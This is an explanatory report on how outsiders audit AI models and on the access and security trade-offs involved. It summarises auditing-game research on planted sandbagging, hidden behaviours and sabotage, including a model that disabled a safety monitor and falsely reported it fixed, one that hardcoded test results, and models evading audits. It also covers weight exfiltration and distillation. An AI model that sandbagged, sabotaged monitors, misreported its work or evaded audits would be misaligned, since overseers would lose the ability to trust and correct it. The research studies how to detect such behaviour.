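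Fine-tuning was the most useful method. The team trained the audited model on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. A single demonstration was enough to bring out Cedar's full ability, and the large improvements convinced the team that it was a sandbagger. The team did not identify Oak as a sandbagger because it ran out of time to try this on the hacking test. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. That overstated the sandbagging, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points.

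Honest models can also improve with this training. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do and not why it scored low. But the method requires correct solutions to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might also resist the training better than these models did.

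Training the models not to refuse requests didn't raise their scores. This suggests that a helpful-only version, which some outside testers get, wouldn't have exposed Cedar or Oak.

The AI Security Institute's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, points out that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often have. Training on one demonstration, though, requires only a fine-tuning service, not the activations that probes need.

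### An automated auditor and 56 models

Auditing games with human players are slow, and nobody can play the same game twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the blue team with an AI agent, which made it possible to run thousands of audits and compare tools one at a time.

Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a stronger method for half of each group.

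The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under study and set that model's system prompt, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Access | Success rate |
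|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | Has the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Has the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
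| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. The helper makes a big difference. When the agent had plain text completion instead, its underlying access was the same, but in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool.

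Four other white-box tools had mixed results. Activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words, were among the best, along with a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict partway through its computation, helped little. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

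Access to internals helped in some cases. On one version of the model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But with two of the black-box tools that used a helper, it identified it in 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic's staff, no white-box tool helped. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, succeeded with a helper in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this hint.

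Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering hindered the agent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

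No tool helped much with the hardest group, the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Average success on these models was 22.2%, and the best tool improved on chat by only 2.1 percentage points.

The black-box tools led, but the best two need more access than an ordinary customer account usually provides. They require an interface that lets the auditor drop the chat format or write in the user's place. Sheshadri and colleagues liken the basic chat setting, which scored 35.5%, to what most commercial interfaces offer. A developer could provide the extra access without exposing activations or weights.

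The models are imperfect too. Mistakes in the training data made some of the first versions write the user's next message after their own answer, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and reran the experiments. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently from a smaller set built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who fails on one of the other six may have failed because there was little hidden behaviour to find.

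### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for signs of bad intentions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it. The other two were benign.

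The audit relied on the models' behaviour. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 instructions, and it could prefill answers and read the models' private reasoning. Samuel Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

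The evidence of sabotage was obvious. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur model changed the code so that the monitor no longer detected anything, then reported the problem as fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Even so, Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage in the other two, but these flags were easy to miss among thousands of transcripts in which all the models, including the benign ones, behaved somewhat erratically. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The automated report would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells.

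An outside auditor might have found this harder, because the models mostly sabotaged work that looked like Anthropic's own and the auditor had to know what such work looks like. In ordinary customers' coding sessions, two of the models did obvious damage at rates below 1%. Knowledge of what a developer's own work looks like is a kind of access that lists of logits and activations leave out.

### Why the results differ

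The experiments seem to contradict one another. Black-box access failed in Anthropic's first game and in AISI's, performed best in AuditBench, and was enough to catch the saboteurs.

This is partly because the auditors had different jobs. In a commentary on the sandbagging game, Taylor and Bloom, two of its researchers, distinguish between finding the right hypothesis and weighing the evidence for one the auditor already has. Anthropic's four teams had to find out what was wrong with a model that certainly had a problem. AISI's blue team knew what to look for but had to avoid flagging models that weren't sandbagging. Every model in AuditBench has a problem to find, and the agent gets ten guesses, so false alarms aren't penalized. Its 58% therefore can't be compared with the blue team's one in five.

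The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, but far less often on models that had learned it from conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits of models with planted medical biases succeeded more often when the models mentioned the bias more openly (a correlation of 0.79). Planting can also make a behaviour unrealistically hard to find. Cedar and Oak underperformed without needing to reason about it, so there was no plan for the blue team to read. Taylor and Bloom expect that a real sandbagger would need to think about when and how to underperform, which might expose it.

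White-box tools in particular have yet to get a fair test. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and often misread what the tools showed it, and people in AISI's game had good probes but didn't trust them, so both results reflect the users as much as the information. *Pando* (2026), a newer benchmark, tries to remove another complication, which is that a model's answers can give away the secret and leave white-box tools with nothing to add. It trains each model to follow a hidden rule that ten sample answers shouldn't be enough to reveal. Agents with and without white-box tools see the same ten samples and have to predict further answers.

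The samples are also small or narrow. The first game had four teams, AISI had one blue team, and a single expert judged the saboteurs. AuditBench has thousands of runs, but its main results come from one base model and one auditing agent.

### What an auditor of a withheld model can take from this

Unlike all of these models, a withheld model has faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours also helps find natural ones. A withheld model may also be much more capable than Llama 3.3 70B and better at noticing when it is being tested. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a saboteur could behave well whenever it suspects an audit.

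The experiments give some guidance on what to ask for. Four kinds of access made a difference: a searchable copy of the training data, fine-tuning on a single example, the model's raw reasoning, and an interface that allows more than chat. A developer could in principle offer all of these while keeping the weights on its own servers. None of the successes clearly depended on the auditor having a copy of the weights, although the replication and the probes on Cedar are reasons to want access to activations.

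The time auditors have also matters. The first phase of AISI's game would have taken four people a full working week, and they still got four of the five models wrong. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

The experiments can't show how much exposure any of this access adds, because AISI and AuditBench used open-weight models and Anthropic didn't give outsiders the weights in its own two games. Training data, the most useful item, may also be one of the hardest to get, since a developer could guard it as closely as its weights.

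AuditBench's success rates can also be used to estimate how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. An auditor with ordinary chat access would find such a behaviour 35.5% of the time, so if they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.0645 / (0.0645 + 0.9), or 6.7%. If an auditor with the best tool finds nothing, it falls to 4.5%. For a model as difficult as AuditBench's hardest group, where the average success rate was 22.2%, a clean audit lowers the chance only to 8.0%.

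## Running outside research on internals without handing over weights

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" access for when an auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but never gets a copy of the weights. A developer can provide all or part of this access by running approved code on sealed hardware, hosting the model on a service that accepts interpretability code, training the model on a researcher's examples, or having the researcher work on site.

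### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is isolated hardware that runs a test on a model while hiding the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Evaluators want to hide their tests because a test loses its value once its questions end up in a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined.

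The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. Anyone can check a signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. A cloud company that inspected that memory on its own machine would find only scrambled data.

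The chip also provides evidence of what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs these fingerprints in a report called an attestation. Before sending any data, each side compares them with the fingerprints of the software it agreed to.

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs the richer person's name and deletes everything else. Both check the attestation, send their balances to the enclave and read the answer. In an AI evaluation, the weights and the test questions take the place of the balances.

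The enclave guarantees only that the agreed program runs. If that program copied the weights into its output, the enclave would release them, so someone has to read the code before it runs.

### One request in the 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this out in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, as a stand-in for a confidential test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The request went through six steps:

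1. Each organisation put its real asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. The researcher used the mock versions to write and test the evaluation code.
2. The researcher submitted the code through OpenMined's program PySyft, with policies on which inputs the code would use, how it would run and what it would output.
3. Staff at both organisations read the code and the policies, checked the attestation if they wished, and signed their approval.
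4. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the enclave ran the questions through the model.
5. The enclave released the results only to the researcher who had started the job, then deleted what was left and shut down.
6. Throughout, a shared log recorded the actions taken so that both organisations could check them.

The setup hid the model's weights from AISI and AISI's questions from Anthropic. But Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture (the arrangement of its layers), according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Revealing the architecture didn't matter for GPT-2, but developers often keep the architecture of their newest models secret.

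Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results accounted for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. This was about half an hour for a simple program that put five questions to GPT-2, a tiny model whose versions have between 124 million and about 1.5 billion weights. Charnock and colleagues also point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online simultaneously. An evaluator who revised a test in response to its results would need new approval for each change to the code.

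The pilot used only prompts and outputs. Researchers can submit any Python code, so the procedure would also allow code that reads activations, but this makes it harder to decide what may leave the enclave. For example, a researcher might want to train a lie-detecting probe on a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers that each produce 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a full record of a 1,000-token transcript would take up about 4 gigabytes. A file of that size could instead hold 2 billion of the model's weights, and a reviewer couldn't tell the difference by looking at the numbers. Training the probe inside the enclave would be safer. A probe on one layer has only 16,385 numbers, and the researcher may need only its error rates.

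### Google's test with a proprietary model

The 2024 pilot didn't protect anybody's real secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a later pilot that did, in which outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an American auditing institute, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and the enclave was set up so that Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

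The code that runs a proprietary model may be secret too, and an evaluator who can't read it can't rule out that it sends the prompts to the developer. In 2026, Trask and colleagues proposed letting the developer black out parts of the code while software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These are basic steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, that can't send data anywhere.

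Google didn't manage this for Gemini, which relies on proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to check its fingerprint. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the enclave's attestation. The evaluators had more protection than a contract would have given them, but they still had to trust Google.

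Size is the other obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 such chips. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and Trask and colleagues warned after the first pilot that the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary information about the model. The 2026 team plans a protected cluster as its next step.

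The hardware slows computing by less than 5%, according to Nvidia, and companies already use it for consumer products. Google Cloud, for example, runs part of Apple's private AI service on protected versions of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In the Gemini pilot, legal agreements and code review took more time than the computing. NIST, the American standards institute, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

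A developer can't check prompts for misuse if they are hidden from it. This matters most with a helpful-only version of a withheld model. The developer can still approve the code, limit the number of questions and restrict who receives the answers.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain a dangerous model, because if the model altered its own weights or test environment, the attestation would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems doubtful for the system they describe, which fingerprints the software as it loads and would have to keep taking new measurements to detect a later change.

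### Attacks on confidential hardware

Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by recovering traces of data left in parts of a processor that different programs share, by disturbing the chip so that it makes a mistake they can exploit, and by inferring secrets from side effects such as how long a computation takes. Users also have to trust the chip's lowest-level software, which AMD and Intel don't publish. If a chip's secret keys leaked, an attacker could forge its attestations.

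Flaws also arise in the systems that companies build around the chips. WhatsApp has a service that uses enclaves to process private messages with AI, relying on the same AMD and Nvidia technologies as the 2024 pilot. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. The audit led to fixes, but a one-off evaluation is unlikely to get as much scrutiny as a service for millions of people.

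Who is harmed if a dishonest operator breaks into the enclave depends partly on where it runs. If it runs in the developer's own data centre, the operator gains the evaluator's questions, since the developer already has the weights. If it runs on someone else's cloud, the weights are at risk too. A developer with a withheld model therefore has good reason to host the enclave itself, which leaves the evaluator with more of the risk.

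### Remote interpretability services

When researchers don't need to keep anything secret from the host, a simpler arrangement is enough. The host runs a model, and researchers send code that reads or changes its activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service led by Northeastern University, does this for open-weight models.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a researcher prompts Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the" and sets three of the numbers inside one of its middle layers to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code with a program called NNsight.

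NNsight turns those lines into a list of operations, notes where each one attaches to the model, and sends the list to NDIF rather than running the code on the researcher's computer. NDIF's servers run the model, carry out the operations at the right layers and return only the values the researcher marked for saving. The changes affect only that request, so many researchers can share one copy of the model.

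Remote access supports most research on internals, including probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, gradients and some kinds of training. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the hosted models and offers checkpoints on demand. Researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the service free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Remote access also saves time because the model is already loaded. In tests on models of up to 66 billion weights, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that remote experiments ran faster than local ones once a model had about 3 billion weights.

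*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller European version, a server at a German university opened to 16 researchers for about six weeks. It had eight graphics chips, and the largest model, with 70 billion weights, took up five of them. The researchers mostly copied activations from one run into another or read off what the model would predict partway through its computation. Toward the end, they sent over 700 requests on the busiest day. They rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, but complained of slow downloads of activation data and occasional interruptions.

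NDIF doesn't host closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically offer the same service for their own closed models while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to do so. Anthropic has a similar internal tool, Garçon, which lets staff inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code the user writes, so it isn't safe for several people to share one copy of a model, and giving each user a separate copy is expensive. NNsight's lists of operations are easier to isolate from each other than arbitrary code, and would probably be easier to screen.

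Before using NDIF for a withheld model, a developer would still have to block requests for weights and cap how much data each user could take away. NNsight lets researchers examine a copy of the weights, which is harmless only because anyone can already download them. Researchers also start by downloading a description of the model's structure, so NDIF reveals the architecture, as the 2024 enclave did.

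### Fine-tuning interfaces and on-site work

A fine-tuning interface lets a researcher train a private version of the model on examples they upload, while the developer keeps the weights of both versions. Researchers can use it to draw out hidden abilities, as in AISI's sandbagging game, and could also use it to compare a model's safety before and after further training, as Tlaie and Farrell suggest.

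Many such services leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. One copy of the model can then serve many researchers, each with their own adapter. But an adapter may change the model less than full training would, so failing to bring out a hidden ability with one is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

The interface for fine-tuning is simple, but the developer still needs to supervise its use. A researcher can train away the model's refusals. To prevent this, the developer has to read the training examples, which show it what the researcher is testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learn how to get around its protections. A developer can limit the damage by letting only named people use the fine-tuned version and deleting it afterwards.

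On-site work could support every kind of research, including searches of the training data, because the researcher uses the developer's own machines and tools. Tlaie and Farrell call it the preferred format for deep evaluations, but judged it unfeasible in March 2025. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits: screening, escorts, rooms for reading documents, accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. They recommend a dedicated liaison because developers may not have experienced staff to spare. Visitors can still remember what they see, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

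| Method | Research it supports | What the developer can't see | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Prompt-based tests so far; in principle, any code that both sides approve | Test questions and, if agreed, the answers | Code review, legal agreements and coordination; under 5% of computing speed |
| Remote interpretability service | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, gradients | Nothing, unless combined with an enclave | Chips kept running for researchers; slow downloads of activations |
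| Fine-tuning interface | Drawing out hidden abilities; comparing safety before and after training | Nothing, unless combined with an enclave | A training run for each experiment; checks on the examples |
| On-site work | All of the above, plus searches of training data | Very little | Travel, screening, escorts and staff time |

### What developers offer

As of late 2026, no developer is publicly known to let outsiders read activations, compute gradients or run their own code on a withheld model through any of these methods. The closest case is the evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but Google already sold access to that model and the evaluators studied only its answers. NDIF describes the services behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black-box only. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, while a few government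 institutes had tried somewhat deeper access, such as reading a model's reasoning.

Confidential arrangements may exist. Trask and colleagues write in their 2026 report that many evaluators receive the weights themselves for high-stakes work such as probing activations, but that this usually requires a close relationship with the developer. Their example is evaluators who work for the developer.

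## How outside access can leak a model

Developers often cite security when they limit what outsiders can do with their models. In May 2026 RUSI published a study of which kinds of access create which risks. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluation organisations, mostly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google, which makes such access decisions itself, funded the work. The study covers only closed models and evaluators outside government, so it leaves out bodies such as AISI.

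### Seven kinds of risk

The taskforce sorted the risks into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods to build something similar. Model manipulation means changing the model, for instance by removing its safety training or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). A safety bypass means getting past the model's protections without changing the model, using a carefully written prompt or instructions hidden in a document the model reads.

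The other three are familiar to any company with outside users. Accidental exposure is a leak caused by a mistake. Credential compromise is the theft of an approved user's login. Access persistence means an account still works after the approved period ends. The taskforce also rated weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm. It treats weaponisation as something that could result from the other seven.

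Hurel and colleagues' examples range from attempts to copy AI models to break-ins through ordinary business software. In August 2025, for instance, Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't necessarily involve evaluators, that some of the threats are hypothetical, and that companies disclose few incidents. They focus on what people do with access and mostly leave out harm that a model causes without human direction.

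### How the risks vary with the type of access

The taskforce then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Four of the eight types matter most here:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Seeing training data |
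|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
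| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, and queries and evaluation results as the least risky overall. They call the ratings "merely indicative". The ratings are expert judgements informed by published research and known incidents, and aren't based on a count of actual leaks.

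The ratings also don't measure how bad each outcome would be. Queries get a high rating for safety bypass and only a medium one for theft, but a bypass normally lasts for one session, while a thief can keep a stolen model for good. The bypass rating means little for evaluators who use a helpful-only model, which has no refusals to get around.

Reading internals is rated high for theft risk mainly because users could copy the weights directly, so developers can learn little from the rating about remote interpretability services that return only activations.

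Access to training data is rated high risk for both capability reconstruction and accidental exposure. This is awkward for auditors, because access to the data helped more than anything else in Anthropic's auditing game. Credential compromise is a medium risk in all four columns and a high risk for access to the computers that run the model, which some on-site researchers might need.

### How long it would take to copy the weights

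Routes to stealing a model differ greatly in speed, and sending the weights out through the model's output tokens is a slow one. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Suppose an approved evaluator can receive 10 million output tokens a day, and the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷. Each token can then carry at most 17 bits, so the evaluator could receive at most 170 million bits a day, or about 21 megabytes. At that rate, moving the whole model would take about 47,000 days, or 129 years.

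A model's answers don't normally contain its weights, so an insider, malware or the model itself would have to encode them in the text for a thief to extract. Someone who could hide data in 100 billion tokens a day, spread across a large public service, would need less than five days to get the weights out. Doing this through a small group of vetted users with a daily cap on output would be very slow.

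Deeper access makes the channel much wider. If the trillion-weight model had the same layers as Llama 3.1 405B (126 of them, with 16,384 numbers per token each) and the interface returned each number in two bytes, the same 10 million tokens a day could carry far more:

| What the interface returns | Bits per token | Time to carry 8 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | 17 | 129 years |
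| Activations from one layer | 262,000 | 3 days |
| The score of every possible next token | 2.1 million | 9 hours |
| Activations from all 126 layers | 33 million | 35 minutes |

These times only show how much data could pass through the interface. A researcher who downloads activations for 35 minutes doesn't end up with the weights. But a developer whose interface returns raw activations can no longer rely on limited bandwidth to prevent theft. It has to check what passes through or return something much smaller, such as a finished probe.

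### Recovering part of a model from its outputs

The sum above applies only if someone smuggles the weights into the output. *Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could recover some of a model's weights without such help. Using ordinary access to OpenAI's interface, the researchers recovered the final layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. That layer turns the last activations into a score for each possible token. Their copy matched the original except for differences that don't affect the model's outputs.

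The attack also showed that Ada represents each token internally with 1,024 numbers and Babbage with 2,048. The researchers found this number for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

According to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team first thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. It warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its service after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024, before the team published the paper.

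One layer is far from a working model, and the companies have closed this route. The episode still matters for grey-box access because it shows that seemingly harmless interface details can reveal weights. A developer that gives evaluators more detailed outputs than its customers get should check that it isn't reopening a route it has already closed.

### Why distillation needs much less data

A distiller can imitate a model without having its weights. They start with their own model, the student, which has already learned language from ordinary text. They send prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, save its answers, and fine-tune the student to make those answers more likely. The student begins to solve similar problems in similar ways, though its weights remain different from the teacher's.

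Deeper access makes each answer more useful to the student. If the teacher returns only the word "hypotenuse", the student learns only that word. If the teacher also returns probabilities, the student can learn that "hypotenuse" had a probability of 0.90 and "base" 0.04. The teacher's written reasoning is even more useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models, and in February 2026 it sent a memo on the subject to a US House committee. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to the memo, as quoted by Just Security.

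Anthropic has published more figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies in February of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies and gave totals for five of them:

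| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

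At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June.

Even the smallest of these campaigns may have been worth the effort, and it would fit within a modest allowance. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens long, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges come to 150 million tokens, which the evaluator with 10 million tokens a day could collect in 15 days. That much text amounts to about 2.6 billion bits, 0.03% of the size of the trillion-weight model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take the same evaluator 41 years. A cap on output can therefore rule out the largest campaigns but not the smallest. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than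 these campaigns collected.

The figures measure how much the companies took, and are only weak evidence of how much their models improved. Some of the exchanges may never have become training data, because Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed Claude's answers to their own customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic also has an interest in these claims, since it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. When Anthropic made its first accusations, TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly.

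The American government has since supported the general claim. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

### Distilling a withheld model

All the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted models that anyone could buy. The company had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. This is some evidence that vetting works, since a distiller who depends on thousands of fake accounts will struggle to get them all approved. But vetted programmes can attract fraud too. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and said it had tightened its checks on them.

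A distiller may not need the withheld model. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5, the public model in the same class as Mythos, to train its Kimi K3. Much of what a withheld model can do may leak through a related public model, and vetted access would not cause that part of the exposure.

The tier adds access to abilities that the public version's safeguards block. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards interfered, and turned to two models with weaker safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 and one from another American company. A vetted version of a model without those safeguards would be a more attractive target. A model distilled from it wouldn't inherit its protections. Anthropic also found that distilled models can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied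 exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Some of the access that helps auditors also helps distillers. Raw reasoning was one kind of access that made a difference in the auditing experiments, and it was also the main target of Alibaba's campaign. Claude's interface now summarises the reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training but also gives honest evaluators less to examine. A developer can show the full text only to approved evaluators, but then has to watch those accounts more closely.

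### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its new language model, LLaMA. The complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors and poor protection. Whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately, though Meta didn't intend the leak.

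The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 130 gigabytes, which someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download in about three hours. Meta could not recall downloaded copies. If the researchers had used LLaMA through an interface, a dishonest researcher could have shared a login or saved many answers, but Meta could have closed the account.

When outsiders hold the weights, the number of recipients matters a great deal because any one of them can leak the model. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 recipients, it is over 99%. Vetting can lower the chance that each recipient leaks the model, but it would have to be extremely reliable to offset a large number of recipients. The same calculation applies to stolen logins,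 except that the developer can end the damage by revoking the login.

### Which controls close which routes

Hurel and colleagues propose controls for most of the risks they identify. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for the contractual ones with the evaluator.

| Risk | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; work environments that block exports; logging of sessions; screening of staff; watermarks in outputs; a duty to destroy data |
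| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task; need-to-know approval; review of query patterns; a ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning; time limits on red-teaming; agreed procedures for reporting flaws |
| Weaponisation | Access that depends on clearance or scope; vetting; a duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
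| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; data-loss prevention software; training; a duty to report incidents |
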